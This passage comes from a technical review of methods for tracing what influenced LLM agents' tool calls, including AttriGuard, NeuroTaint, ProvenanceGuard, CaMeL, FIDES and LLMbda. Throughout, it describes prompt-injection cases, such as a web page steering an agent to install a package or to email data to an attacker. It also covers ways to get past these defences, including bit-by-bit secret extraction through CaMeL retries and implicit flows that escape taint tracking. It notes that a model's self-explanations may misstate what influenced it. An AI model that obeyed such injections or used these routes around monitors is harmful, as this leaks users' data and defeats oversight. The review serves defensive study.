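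In about a fifth of Qwen3-8B's replies in the study, the model was so confident that it gave other tokens less than 1% of the probability. Xu and colleagues compared the methods on the most confident fifth of each model's replies. The original GIF, which uses only the next token, had an AUROC between 49.2% and 65.0%. Summing its scores over the first 32 tokens raised this to between 62.5% and 75.3%. Leave-one-out reached 84.2% to 88.9%, and Sightline reached 90.9% to 96.0%.

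Removal does better here because taking out the passage that determined the reply usually changes the reply, even when the model had assigned that reply a high probability. Removal fails when the reply stays likely without the passage. If the reply's probability is at least m both with and without the passage, the leave-one-out score is at most (1 − m)/m, or about 0.02 for m = 0.98.

The result also depends on what replaces the passage. Xu and colleagues tested 906 pairs of an input and a confident reply. They generated new replies after deleting the input, replacing it with a plausible alternative, and replacing it with the values of three other inputs. In 84 true links, the plausible alternative left the reply unchanged but another value changed it. Leave-one-out detected 46.4% of these links, ContextCite 61.9% and Sightline 79.8%.

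Štorek and colleagues present GIF's ability to "certify zero flow" as an advantage over attention. In their example, an agent turns a user's private notes into a public comment that includes a neighbour's name but not his address. GIF assigns the address a flow of zero, while last-layer attention assigns it 9%. Zero may well be right here, but a score near zero can also mean that the model was certain, so the score alone can't rule out a passage's influence.

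### Why GIF does better in its own tests

Štorek and colleagues report "near-perfect recall" for GIF, meaning it finds almost all policy violations, even without a second model to judge the results. But in tests by Xu and colleagues, the 32-token version scored only 59.6 to 67.8 on the 100-point accuracy measure. When set to miss 1% of true links, it removed about 1% of the false ones on three models and 12% on the fourth. Both sets of results can be right because the tasks were very different.

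Štorek and colleagues tested whether GIF could help find sessions in which an agent broke the policy. They used AgentDojo, MSB, which covers attacks through MCP tools, and AgentDAM, which tests whether web agents leak private data. For each tool call, GIF ranked the tokens in the context. They then measured what share of the top tokens belonged to an injected instruction or to private data, and checked whether this share was higher in sessions that broke the policy. Using the top 50 tokens, the AUROC averaged over six models was 91% on AgentDojo, 92% on MSB and 75% on AgentDAM. The attention scores from RTBAS reached 84%, 76% and 57%.

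The results tables for this test contain AUROC and a measure that combines precision and recall, but not recall alone. High recall is also easy to achieve if false alarms are allowed. For example, conservative propagation has perfect recall because it reports every link.

Xu and colleagues required a decision about every input to every call, including inputs that nobody had tampered with. They also compared scores from different calls, which puts GIF at a disadvantage. The matrix F is the same for every passage within a call, so a confident model lowers all the scores together and can leave their order unchanged. But a decisive input to a confident call may score lower than an unused input to an uncertain one. This probably explains much of the difference, although neither study tested it.

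GIF therefore seems better suited to deciding what to read first than to removing labels. Štorek and colleagues used it to pick a few passages for a second model, which judged whether a tool call broke the policy. Given the top three passages, Qwen 3 8B did about as well on AgentDojo and MSB as GPT-5.5 did given the whole session, and cost less than an eightieth as much.

The scores can even come from a much smaller model. On AgentDojo, replacing the model that had produced the session with Qwen 3 0.6B changed the detection results by at most 0.9 percentage points. *AttriBoT* reported less favourable results for small models, but it measured how well the scores agreed, whereas detection only required the right passages to rank near the top.

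In another AgentDojo session, an injected instruction told the agent to forward the text of a certain email to an attacker. The agent wrote to the attacker's address but sent different text, so the benchmark counted the attack as a failure. GIF traced 31% of the flow into the recipient's address back to the injected instruction. An investigator would want to know that the injection influenced the choice of recipient, but a benchmark that records only success or failure misses this.

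### Replaying a tool call with altered observations

He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, apply the but-for question while the agent is running. AttriGuard checks each tool call before the agent program carries it out, and doesn't need the model's probabilities or internal states. Instead of deleting the tool results, it rewrites them so that they keep their facts but lose their force as instructions:

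1. The agent's model proposes a tool call from the full context.
2. A second model rewrites the tool results. It turns structured data into plain sentences and changes "You should send the report" into "The text states that the report should be sent". A stricter setting also weakens claims that one step is necessary for another.
3. The agent's model runs again on the user's request, the agent's own earlier messages and tool calls, and the rewritten results.
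4. If an equivalent call appears in this second run, the agent program carries out the original call. Otherwise AttriGuard blocks it and returns a warning to the agent.

He and colleagues define the quantity behind this test as the control effect of the observations on a call c:

CE(c) = log P(c | original observations) − log P(c | rewritten observations).

This resembles a leave-one-out score for all the tool results together. If rewriting them lowers the probability of a call from 0.90 to 0.01, the control effect is ln 90, or about 4.5. AttriGuard doesn't compute this number, but a call with an effect this large will almost always be missing from the second run.

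The researchers tested AttriGuard on AgentDojo with four standard types of injected text, in 882 cases each. No attack succeeded on Gemini 2.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B, compared with up to 33% of attacks on the undefended agents. An attacker who knew the defence and had 200 attempts per case succeeded in 6.6% of 61 cases with Gemini and 9.8% with Llama. Attacks of this kind succeeded in 25% to 82% of cases against the other defences they tested. AttriGuard roughly tripled the running time.

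AttriGuard has a narrower purpose than tracing dependence. Suppose the web page in the datefix session recommends the package and the agent proposes to install it. The rewritten page still mentions datefix, so the second run may propose the same installation. AttriGuard would then allow the call, although the package name came from the page. If a call passes, the agent would probably have made it without being told to, but the call may still depend on the tool results.

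Rewriting all the results at once handles the case of two copies on different websites, but when a call is blocked, you can't tell which page was responsible for it. AttriGuard also leaves the agent's own messages unchanged, and these may contain another copy. If the agent wrote "next I must install datefix" two steps earlier, that sentence is still in the context of the second run.

He and colleagues excluded tasks in which the user asks the model to follow instructions in a text, such as "Complete the to-do list in this file". Every action in such a task depends on the file, as the user intended. A test of dependence doesn't distinguish such a task from an attack unless the investigator also considers what the user authorised.

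### Random variation between runs

An investigator who can read the model's probabilities can compare a context with and without a passage in two passes. Otherwise, the investigator has to generate several replies for each version and count how often each result occurs, because a difference between two replies may be due to chance. For example, if the agent installs datefix with probability 0.9 whether or not the page is in the context, one run with the page and one without it will differ in whether the agent installs datefix 18% of the time.

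By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a probability of 0.9 from one of 0.8 takes about 200 runs with the page and 200 without. Distinguishing 0.982 from 0.976 takes about 8,600 runs of each kind. Repeated runs can therefore detect large effects but are a poor way to detect small ones.

Greedy decoding doesn't remove all the variation. He and colleagues set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the choice, to zero and fixed the random seeds where they could, but some results still changed between runs. They suspect that providers send requests to different versions of a model or to different hardware. If an investigator repeats a call weeks after an incident, the provider may also have replaced the model.

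AttriGuard also has to decide when two calls count as the same. It first looks for a call to the same tool with the same arguments. If only the tool matches, a second model judges whether the original call still fits the user's request. In a test with GPT-4.1-mini, requiring identical arguments instead lowered the share of ordinary tasks completed from 70.6% to 64.7%. The looser check makes the defence more usable, but when the arguments differ, the result depends on the second model's judgement.

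False alarms add up over a long task. AgentDojo's travel tasks can take up to 18 tool calls. If each legitimate call has an independent 2% chance of being absent from the second run, all 18 will pass only 70% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B completed about 20% fewer travel tasks with AttriGuard than without it, which He and colleagues attribute to the model making different tool calls in the two runs even without an attack.

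### One call and the whole run

AttriGuard keeps the agent's earlier actions fixed and compares only the next call. If the second run chose its own actions from the start, small harmless differences would build up, and after a few steps the two runs would no longer have matching calls to compare. Keeping the history fixed prevents this, but it means the method tests only whether one call depends on the tool results, given the agent's earlier actions.

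Suppose page 5 contains a link to page 12, and page 12 recommends datefix. The agent follows the link and then installs the package. If the investigator deletes page 5 from the context of the last call, page 12 is still there and the installation remains just as likely. But the agent would not have found page 12 without reading page 5, so the installation depends on page 5 in the run as a whole, even though deleting it from the last call has no effect.

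Deleting a page also leaves in place any plan, summary or note that the model wrote after reading it. Every later reply may also derive from the page, so in practice the investigator can remove its influence completely only by restarting the session from just before the agent read it.

A restart can test the page's effect on the whole run, but it is harder to carry out and interpret. The log contains results only for the tool calls the agent made in the original run. If the new run requests a different web page or runs a different command, the investigator has to fetch that page as it is now, or run the command on a copy of the machine as it was then. Random variation also accumulates over the run. If each of 30 steps has a 5% chance of coming out differently even when nothing has changed, only 21% of restarts will repeat the original run. The investigator therefore needs many restarts both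 with and without the page being tested, and each may involve hundreds of tool calls.

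## Reconstructing dependence from the text of the log

Months after an incident, the model and the web pages may no longer be available for a rerun, leaving only the logged text of the prompts, the model's replies, the tool calls and their results. The log can still give some evidence of what influenced an action, because models often copy or reword the texts they act on.

In the datefix session, the investigator would start by searching the context for the package name. If only the web page contains it, the name probably came from there, although the model may also have learned it in training. If the project file contains it too, the search can't show which of the two the name came from.

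A search for matching text can also miss the source, because models summarise, translate and paraphrase. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a web page with a hidden instruction to reword a confidential patient note in polished language and put it into a research memo. The agent's memo then describes the patient's cancer and treatment in new words.

An input can change which tool the agent calls without leaving any text in the call. Suppose the agent reads on a web page that an installed library is compromised, and deletes the library's folder. The call contains only the folder's path, which came from the project file. A text comparison would therefore trace the call to the project file, but the agent would not have deleted the folder without the web page.

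### Comparing texts at each sensitive call

Cai and colleagues built NeuroTaint to find all these kinds of influence in the log of a finished run. A policy file lists the tools whose results may contain an attacker's text, such as web search, and the tools whose calls can do harm, such as sending email or running code. For each of these sensitive calls, NeuroTaint looks for earlier tool results that influenced it.

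NeuroTaint first builds a graph with a node for each tool call. Labels on the edges identify the tool result the data came from. When the agent saves a text to memory, NeuroTaint saves the labels with it and restores them when a later session retrieves the text. In one test case, an agent stores a financial forecast and uses it in a report three days later, in a session whose log doesn't contain the original document. Refused tool calls belong in the graph too, because the model receives the refusal, which adds information to the context.

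NeuroTaint then compares the arguments of the sensitive call with every labelled text that could have reached it, starting with the cheapest method:

1. It looks for a random marker that it added to the tool result when the result arrived. If the marker appears in the call, the model copied from that result. This works only if NeuroTaint was already running during the session.
2. It finds the longest sequence that the two texts share and divides its length by the length of the shorter text. A result of 0.15 or more counts as a match.
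3. It uses a small model to turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures how similar the two lists are. The threshold is 0.60, or 0.85 for texts retrieved from memory.
4. It splits a long text into chunks of a few sentences and compares each chunk with the call, because one relevant paragraph barely changes the embedding of a whole web page.

The threshold of 0.15 is very low. Suppose the last command in the session with 30 web pages is "pip install --upgrade" followed by the name of a library. Every page recommends a command that begins with the same three words, so each page contains at least three of the last command's four words. If NeuroTaint counts in words, each page scores at least 0.75 and all 30 match.

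### Asking a model what would have happened

If no text matches, NeuroTaint uses a language model as a judge. It replaces the tool result with a neutral placeholder, such as "No relevant information found", and gives the judge the original and altered histories. The judge predicts whether the agent would still make the same call given the altered history, and outputs a confidence score between 0 and 1. If the prediction is no, NeuroTaint reports the tool result as an influence.

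In the case of the deleted folder, the judge would probably answer correctly that, without the warning, the agent would have had no reason to delete anything. But NeuroTaint might not call the judge here, because it does so only when the text comparisons find nothing. If the policy lists project files as possible sources, the folder's path would match the project file, and NeuroTaint would presumably stop searching.

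The question resembles the replay tests in AttriGuard, but judging by the prompt that Cai and colleagues published, NeuroTaint doesn't rerun the agent and instead has one model predict what another would have done. NeuroTaint also replaces only one source at a time, so, like leave-one-out scoring, it can miss both of two pages when each contains an instruction that would have caused the action on its own.

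In the tests, the method added only 0.25 seconds per unit of the run on average, and a question to the judge took 457 tokens. Long sessions would need far more tokens. If the context has 50,000 tokens, the two versions of the history come to 100,000 tokens per question, and checking 30 pages for a single command would take 3 million.

### How much the TaintBench results show

Cai and colleagues knew of no benchmark that labelled which sources had reached which calls, so they built TaintBench, which has 400 scenarios, 20 for each of 20 agent frameworks. In half of the scenarios, a source is supposed to influence a sensitive call. They ran each scenario five times with GPT-4.1 mini as the agent and took the majority result.

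They compared NeuroTaint with a baseline based on FIDES, a planner by Costa and colleagues that enforces policies on labelled data. In the table, F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall.

| | NeuroTaint | FIDES baseline |
|---|---|---|
| True flows found, out of 200 | 187 | 108 |
| False alarms, out of 200 | 16 | 106 |
| Precision | 0.921 | 0.505 |
| Recall | 0.935 | 0.540 |
| F1 | 0.928 | 0.522 |

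NeuroTaint found 28 of the 30 flows that crossed sessions or agents, while the baseline found five. Saving labels with stored memories clearly helps. NeuroTaint also found 37 of the 40 cases in which a source changed whether or which sensitive tool the agent called, compared with 17 for the baseline. Some of these cases may be easier to detect than they sound. In the paper's main example, a poisoned search result tells the agent to send its data to a web address, and the resulting call contains that same address, although Cai and colleagues write that such attacks leave no data in the call.

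The FIDES baseline is weak. A rule that flagged all 400 scenarios would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.667, which is better than the baseline's 0.522. In four frameworks the baseline flagged nothing, and these account for 40 of its 92 misses. Without those frameworks, its F1 would be 0.578, and NeuroTaint's would be 0.927. Conservative propagation shouldn't miss flows within a session if the labels are complete, so the way the researchers labelled or connected the tools probably caused many of the baseline's misses.

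FIDES also has a different purpose, which is to stop calls that break a policy. For that, it only has to detect that untrusted data could have reached the call, not identify the responsible source. The two systems were almost equal on two benchmarks by other researchers, which label unsafe actions instead of flows. Their F1 scores were 0.994 and 0.993 on the basic version of InjecAgent, and both scored 0.760 on 79 cases from ToolEmu.

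TaintBench's labels are based on what each scenario was designed to do, not on what happened in each run. Two of the researchers checked all 400 scenario templates and a sample of runs before they compared the detectors. When Claude Opus 4.6 was the agent, NeuroTaint's recall fell to 0.547. Cai and colleagues suggest that stronger models stop some attacks before the sensitive call. The benchmark still counts those runs as true flows, so a detector that correctly finds no influence is scored as having missed a flow.

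The false alarms matter most for an investigator. TaintBench includes 14 scenarios in which the source and the call share a topic but no information flowed between them, and NeuroTaint flagged all 14. It raised only two false alarms in the other 186 scenarios without a flow. But agents mostly read pages about the topic they're working on, so a shared topic is normal in a real log. If half of the 200 scenarios without a flow had involved a shared topic, NeuroTaint's precision would have been about 65%.

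The researchers also used a stricter similarity threshold, 0.95, for what they call "safe-control policies". If these are the policies of the scenarios without a flow, the stricter threshold would partly explain why there were so few false alarms.

### Checking whether the context supports an action

*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) describes ProvenanceGuard, a tool that uses the text of the log to check tool calls before they run. It allows a call only if it can trace the call to evidence in the user's request, the tool documentation or earlier tool results. It is meant to catch unintentional mistakes, such as sending $30 to someone when the user wanted to request $30 from them.

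The check has three stages, and a language model makes the judgements in each:

1. The tool has to fit the current step of the agent's plan. Tools that only read data skip the whole check.
2. Each argument that should come from the context needs a piece of evidence from which its value can be derived. For example, a payment of $1,700 can be derived from two months' rent at $850. An argument that the agent is supposed to write itself, such as the body of an email, is exempt.
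3. The context must leave only one reasonable action. The model answers this without knowing which call the agent proposed, so that it doesn't simply justify that call.

She and colleagues tested this with 11 different models as the judge. For comparison, they gave the same models a single prompt asking whether the call matched what the user wanted. The table shows averages over the 11 models:

| | ProvenanceGuard | Single prompt |
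|---|---|---|
| Wrong runs missed, Agent-SafetyBench (148 runs) | 2.1% | 44.3% |
| Wrong runs missed, WorkBench (62 runs) | 18.7% | 32.4% |
| Successful runs interrupted, WorkBench (326 runs) | 13.0% | 31.2% |
| Correct runs interrupted, Agent-SafetyBench (34 runs) | 14.5% | 10.9% |

Breaking the question into stages clearly helps, especially when the user's request is vague, as it is in most Agent-SafetyBench cases. The increase in the last row wasn't statistically significant, but 34 runs are too few to rule out a real increase.

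However, evidence that supports an action may not have caused it. In the datefix session, ProvenanceGuard would accept the package name if any earlier tool result contained it, even if that result was the attacker's web page. If the project file and the page both name datefix, either can serve as the evidence. An investigator learns more when nothing in the context supports an argument, because then the model probably guessed it or reproduced it from training, or the log is incomplete.

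### Recording links without judging them

*Agent libOS* leaves this kind of judgement out of its record. For each action, it keeps a tree of entries for the model call, the tool call, the permission decision, any human approval and the outcome. If a crash makes it unclear whether an action outside the system took place, it leaves the outcome marked as unknown.

Each model call also has a list of the stored texts that the software considered for the context. The list shows which texts were included, whether they were complete, shortened or summarised, and why others were left out. An investigator might learn from it that the project file was cut off before the line that names datefix, in which case the model can't have received that line from that copy of the file.

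These links are only structural and can't show which included texts affected the output, so *Agent libOS* never removes a label just because the model seems not to have used an input. An optional classifier can send a request to a human or block an automatic approval, but it can't grant a missing permission. Provenance tools could treat model judges the same way, letting a verdict add a suspicion but never remove a label.

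### What a judge's verdict is worth

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of tracing methods for agents, sorts the links in a provenance graph by how they came about. The software records some links as it runs, a person or model infers others afterwards, and the agent declares some, for example by citing a source. Whether an action depended on an input can only be inferred, however detailed the log is, because the question concerns a run that didn't happen. The survey concludes that without replay, a log can help reconstruct a run but can't support claims about what would have happened otherwise.

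A judge's verdict on dependence is therefore an inference, and its quality varies a lot between models. On WorkBench, ProvenanceGuard missed 0.3% of the wrong runs with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge and 51.0% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. In another test by Cai and colleagues, four models reviewed the same 203 flows that NeuroTaint had flagged and decided which actions to block. The number blocked ranged from 126 to 179.

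Asking the same judge several times helps only against random errors. If a judge is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of five answers is right 94% of the time. But if a misleading passage in the log causes the error, all five answers may be wrong. The confidence score from NeuroTaint's judge doesn't solve this either. The model writes that number itself, and nobody has checked how often the judge is right when the score is, say, 0.9. The judge also reads any text an attacker put into the log, and neither study tested attacks aimed at the judge.

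Judges cost less than an analyst, but the cost adds up if they check every call. ProvenanceGuard averaged 3.6 model calls per case. With four commercial models, it cost about 1.1 cents per case, compared with 0.3 cents for the single prompt. With a small model on a local machine, it took 7.5 seconds per case.

Judges can still save an investigator a lot of reading. In TaintBench, NeuroTaint as a whole caught 93.5% of the true flows and raised false alarms in 8% of the scenarios without a true flow. If these rates held for each page in the 30-page session, NeuroTaint would flag about three pages for the last command, with a 6.5% chance of missing the true source. An investigator could start with those three pages, but that risk is too high to rule out the other 27. Pages on such similar topics would probably also cause more false alarms.

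### The reasons a model gives

Many logs also contain the model's own explanation, such as "The project file requires datefix, so I will install it." This explanation is also model output. Wang and colleagues write in their survey that a model may cite a passage it didn't use or act on a memory it never mentions. The web page may have led the model to install the package even though the explanation mentions only the project file.

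An explanation that comes before a tool call can affect the call, but it may omit other influences, and it may depend on the web page too. An explanation that comes after the call can't have influenced it. Some providers return only a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the original. An explanation is still a useful lead, and if the model is available, the investigator can test it by removing the passage it mentions and rerunning the call.

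It is hard to say how well any of these methods would work on a complete agent session, because Wang and colleagues catalogued 26 benchmarks and datasets and found none that evaluates the whole provenance chain. Each covers some parts, such as whether evidence supports a claim, whether tool calls are safe, or where a stored memory came from. They may have missed a benchmark that covers more, since they collected the literature by following citations from 15 starting works and rated the benchmarks without an independent second rater.

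## Withholding inputs from the model that acts

Reading attention, removing inputs and comparing texts are all ways to estimate what the model used from a call in which it received everything. An agent program can instead leave a text out of the call. If neither the text nor anything derived from it enters the call, it can't influence the reply, so the log can omit its label without any estimate. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) still treats label propagation through language models as an open problem, with conservative propagation as the only safe rule for now. A program that leaves texts out can still follow that rule, with fewer labels to combine.

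### Answering again from fewer documents

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, applied this idea to models that answer questions from retrieved documents:

1. The model answers from the full context.
2. The software looks for a less restrictive label whose documents would have made nearly the same answer likely.
3. The model answers again, using only the documents that this label covers.
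4. The software discards the first answer and returns the second one with the less restrictive label.

The second step uses perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the model finds a text. It is 1 if the model gives every token a probability of 1, and rises as the tokens become less probable. The software accepts a label if

perplexity(answer | covered documents) − perplexity(answer | all documents) ≤ λ,

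where λ is a tolerance that the developer sets. Suppose that an answer has a perplexity of 1.10 with all documents and 1.25 with only the trusted ones. The difference is 0.15, so the trusted label passes if λ is 0.2.

If the only labels are "trusted" and "untrusted", the software has just one alternative to check, but if each of 14 documents has its own label, there are 2¹⁴ = 16,384 combinations. The search starts with all the documents and skips the subsets of any combination that fails. This saves a lot of computation but can miss a good combination, because removing a distracting document sometimes makes an answer more likely.

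Siddiqui and colleagues tested two variants. In one, the documents are part of the prompt, as in an ordinary agent. The other never gives the model the documents. It finds similar passages in them, uses these to calculate a second set of next-token probabilities, and mixes the two sets:

p = γ · p(from the documents) + (1 − γ) · p(from the model).

Removing a document then changes only the first term, which is cheap to recalculate.

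The tests used Llama 2 with 7 and 70 billion parameters on 64 questions about invented people, each with 14 documents. The prompt variant found exactly the right combinations of documents 86% of the time with either model. The mixing variant did so 53% of the time with the smaller model and 58% with the larger. When asked which documents they had used, the models were right 2% and 13% of the time, respectively.

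News articles were harder. Of 3,465 questions, 647 could be answered without the untrusted article, and the prompt variant correctly relaxed the label for 57% of these with the small model and 39% with the large one. Of all the labels it relaxed, 23% with the small model and 19% with the large one left out an article that the reference answer needed. In a small test on agent conversations, 20 labels could be relaxed, and it relaxed 17 of them with the small model and 19 with the large one.

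As in RTBAS, mistakes in choosing what to leave out can make the second answer worse, but the model can't copy anything from an article it didn't receive.

### What the choice of documents gives away

Siddiqui and colleagues write that the returned answer depends only on the documents its label covers. This is true of the second call alone, but the software used the first answer to choose that call's documents, and the first answer depended on all the documents.

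Suppose the project file recommends datefix, the company wiki recommends another package, calfix, and each text has its own label. The web page also recommends datefix, which leads the model to choose datefix in its first answer. The search finds that the project file alone supports this answer, so the model answers again from the project file, and the installation command carries only the project file's label. If the page had recommended calfix, the search would have picked the wiki and the agent would have installed calfix. The page therefore determined which package the agent installed, although the command doesn't carry the page's label.

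A choice among 16,384 combinations can pass on up to 14 bits in this way. The problem is smaller with only two labels, because the software produces an answer marked "trusted" from all the trusted documents and no others. An untrusted page can therefore affect only whether such an answer appears. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could add distracting text to stop the software from relaxing the label. They treat this as a loss of service, but in a provenance record it is also one bit of influence.

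The leak disappears if the developer fixes the label in advance. For example, the agent program could always leave web pages out of any call that may propose an installation, so the choice of inputs wouldn't depend on what a page contains. Secure multi-execution, an older technique, similarly runs a program once for each security level and gives each run real data only from the levels allowed there. But a developer who wants the agent to look up an error message online can't use the rule about web pages as it stands.

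### Two models with a program between them

In 2023, the software developer Simon Willison proposed a way to let an agent use untrusted text without showing that text to the planner, the model that chooses the tools. A quarantined model with no tools reads the text instead. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's reply in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name.

In CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, the planner writes a whole program in a restricted form of Python before the agent reads anything untrusted. An interpreter then runs the program, tracks the label of each value and checks a policy before each tool call. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomed it after two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress" on these attacks.

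In the datefix session, suppose the developer's request includes the error message. The planner might write this program:

```
page    = search_web(error_message)
project = read_file("pyproject.toml")
name    = ask("Which package fixes this error?", page)
version = ask("Which Python version is this?", project)
install(name, python=version)
```

Each `ask` is a call to the quarantined model with a fresh context. The planner wrote the questions but doesn't receive the page, the project file or the answers. The installation command no longer needs one label for everything:

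| Part of the command | Sources with one model | Sources with two models |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to install a package | Request, project file, web page | Request |
| Package name | Request, project file, web page | Request, web page |
| Python version | Request, project file, web page | Request, project file |

An investigator can now say that the project file could not have supplied the name datefix, and that the web page could not have made the agent install a package instead of editing the code.

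The agent may still install malware, because the plan is to install whatever package the page names. To prevent this, the policy would have to reject package names from untrusted sources. Costa and colleagues point out that summaries have the same weakness, because an email can contain an instruction to return an empty summary, and the quarantined model may obey it.

### The same session as a provenance graph

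The new graph has separate nodes for the calls:

- The request leads to the planner's call, which leads to the program.
- The program and the web page lead to one quarantined call, which leads to the package name.
- The program and the project file lead to another quarantined call, which leads to the Python version.
- The program, the name and the version lead to the interpreter, which runs the installer.

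No path in this graph leads from the page back to the planner's call, but the graph comes from the agent's own log. If the whole agent runs as one process, the kernel still records a single node that has read everything. The kernel's record can confirm only the order of events. If the planner's last reply arrived before the agent first contacted the website, the page can't have influenced the planner's program. The record can't confirm that the interpreter then followed that program.

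System provenance can confirm more if the planner, the interpreter and each quarantined call run as separate processes. If a complete record shows that the planner's process never received data from the others, directly or through a file, the page did not reach the planner. Each quarantined call needs its own process because a shared one would connect the page to the answer about the project file. The interpreter handles both answers, so the kernel connects both sources to the whole installation command. An investigator has to rely on the interpreter's labels to tell which source each argument came from.

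A local model server can undo this separation if one process handles both the planner's calls and the quarantined calls, so the two kinds of call need separate servers. With a remote provider, the investigator has to trust the provider to keep the calls apart.

Any message from the interpreter back to the planner adds an edge to the kernel's graph, which looks the same whether the message contained only a variable name or the text of the page.

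### Hiding and revealing values in FIDES

FIDES, the planner by Costa and colleagues, calls the model after each tool result, like an ordinary agent, so it doesn't need a complete program in advance. Before each call, it hides any part of the result whose label is more restrictive than the conversation's. With an email, for example, the model may receive the date as text but only variable names for the subject and body. The conversation's label stays the same, and the model can still pass the hidden body to another tool. FIDES therefore labels the choice of tool separately from each argument.

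The planning model has two tools for working with hidden values. One reveals a value and adds the value's label to the conversation. The other sends a question about the value to a quarantined model and stores the reply in a new variable. The planning model can restrict the reply to a format, such as yes or no, and the software lets the quarantined model generate only tokens that fit.

How much an agent can do without revealing anything depends on the task. Let S(d) be the set of action sequences that solve a task when the stored data are d. Costa and colleagues call the task data independent if

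⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅,

where the intersection covers all the data the task allows. In other words, one fixed sequence of actions works whatever the data contain. Otherwise the task is data dependent.

Forwarding three emails is data independent, and so is summarising them if a quarantined model writes the summary. Checking three emails for a meeting request and creating a calendar event only if there is one is data dependent. FIDES can do it in five steps:

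1. It reads the emails into variables.
2. It asks the quarantined model whether they contain a meeting request, and allows only yes or no as the answer.
3. It reveals the answer to the planner.
4. If the answer is yes, it asks the quarantined model for the details and keeps them hidden.
5. It creates the event from the hidden details.

After step 3, the conversation is labeled untrusted because of a single yes-or-no answer. FIDES stores the answer's format in the label, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes-or-no answer where it would reject untrusted text.

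The installation program above is data independent. If the developer had written "follow the instructions on this page", the task would be data dependent, because the page's instructions could require any tool. Costa and colleagues count about 20 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks as data dependent. Most of these are in the banking and Slack suites, where they make up over 40% of the tasks.

### Branches, and steps that never ran

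A withheld value can affect an action without appearing in it. Suppose the planner writes this:

```
if ask("Is a time zone package missing?", page) == "yes":
    install("tzdata")
```

The planner chose the package name, but the page determines whether the agent installs it. To record this, the interpreter has to add the label of the condition to every step inside the branch. *SPA* (2026) gives the rule for a step that uses the values x₁, …, x_n as

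label of the step = pc ⊔ λ(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ λ(x_n).

Here λ(x) is the label of x. The term pc, short for "program counter", is the combined label of the context in which the step runs, including any conditions around it.

Steps that the program skips are harder to handle:

```
ok = True
if ask("Does the page warn against tzdata?", page) == "yes":
    ok = False
if ok:
    install("tzdata")
```

If the page contains no warning, the program never runs the line that would have changed `ok`, so the variable keeps its original label. The record of the installation therefore omits the page, even though a warning there would have prevented the installation. This problem has been known since the 1970s, and Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that CaMeL has it because CaMeL raises a variable's label only in the branch the program takes. In their example, an agent emails an outsider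 only if an account balance is above a threshold, and CaMeL allows the email as if it revealed nothing about the balance.

FIDES has a related gap by design. Its guarantee, explicit secrecy, covers only the steps that a run carried out. If g is the combined effect of those steps on the stored data, then whenever two sets of data d₁ and d₂ have the same public part, so do g(d₁) and g(d₂).

For example, suppose an agent posts "A" in a public channel if a secret value is yes and "B" if it is no. In a run where the value is yes, the only step is to post "A". Applied to any other data, this step would still post "A", so the run satisfies explicit secrecy. But anyone who knows the rule and reads the post learns the secret. Taint tracking attaches labels to data as the data move, so it can secure only explicit flows like those in g. When the secret affects only which step the agent takes, taint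 tracking has nothing to label.

Once FIDES has revealed a value to the planner, every later choice of tool carries that value's label, even if the tool's arguments don't. An investigator should therefore check the labels on both the choice and the arguments. These labels don't cover calls that the agent decided not to make.

### Small answers

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so an attacker can't use it to pass a whole instruction to the planner. But a planner that asks 20 such questions about a page can receive 20 bits, enough to select one of about a million packages. A policy that approves each answer separately doesn't limit the total number of bits.

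Garby and colleagues object that when FIDES lets such an answer through, nobody can tell from that run whether the developer intended the exception or the agent leaked something. The idea also lacks a practical test. Most AgentDojo tasks didn't need restricted formats, and Costa and colleagues left them out of their evaluation.

A small answer drawn from a page may be safe enough to act on, but if that answer determined the installation, the page still belongs on the list of sources.

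### Errors and retries

If the quarantined model returns the name of a package that doesn't exist, the installation fails and CaMeL has the planner write a new program. CaMeL censors the error message to keep untrusted text out of the planner's input, but that input still shows that the first program failed. The new program starts without any labels from the failed one, although the page may have caused the failure.

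Garby and colleagues explain that an attacker can use this to extract much more than one bit. A program can be written so that the policy blocks it if the first bit of a secret is 1 and allows it if the bit is 0. Each further attempt tests the next bit, so a 30-bit secret takes 30 attempts. CaMeL can't track this flow because the loop that starts each attempt is ordinary Python code outside the interpreter. Garby and colleagues also found that inserting an untrusted value into trusted text made the result trusted.

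*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) traces part of the difficulty to Python, where errors can redirect a program in ways that are hard to analyse. It recommends a simpler language with bounded loops and explicit conditions. Without such a language, the safe way to log a retry is to record everything the failed program read as a source of the next program.

### A noninterference theorem for agents

Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, to close these gaps. It labels every value and every conversation with a model, and applies the conservative rule within each conversation. A program can get more precise labels by emptying the conversation or by working in a temporary copy of it. Developers can use these operations to write the two-model pattern and many other arrangements. Code written by the model runs with the label of the conversation that produced it.

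LLMbda handles the problem of skipped steps by stopping the program. For example, if a branch depends on a secret, LLMbda stops the program when it tries to add a message to a public conversation inside that branch.

The main theorem compares two runs of the same program. Choose a level m, and imagine an observer who can read only results with labels at or below m. Start the program twice, with inputs that differ only in data above that level. Let P(r) and Q(r) be the probabilities that the observer gets result r in the first and second case. They can add up to less than 1, because some runs never finish or stop when they break a policy. The theorem says that

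Σ max(P(r), Q(r)) ≤ 1,

where the sum covers all results. (Garby and colleagues state this in an equivalent form, as the existence of a third set of probabilities that is at least as large as both.)

Suppose m is the trusted level and two runs differ only in the untrusted web page. With one page, the agent produces a trusted command to install package A with probability 0.6 and package B with probability 0.3, and stops with probability 0.1. With the other page, the probabilities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The larger values for A and B are 0.6 and 0.4, which add up to 1, so the theorem allows this. If the agent never stopped and the probabilities for A and B were 0.6 and 0.4 with one page and 0.4 and 0.6 with the other, the larger values would add up to 1.2, which the theorem rules out.

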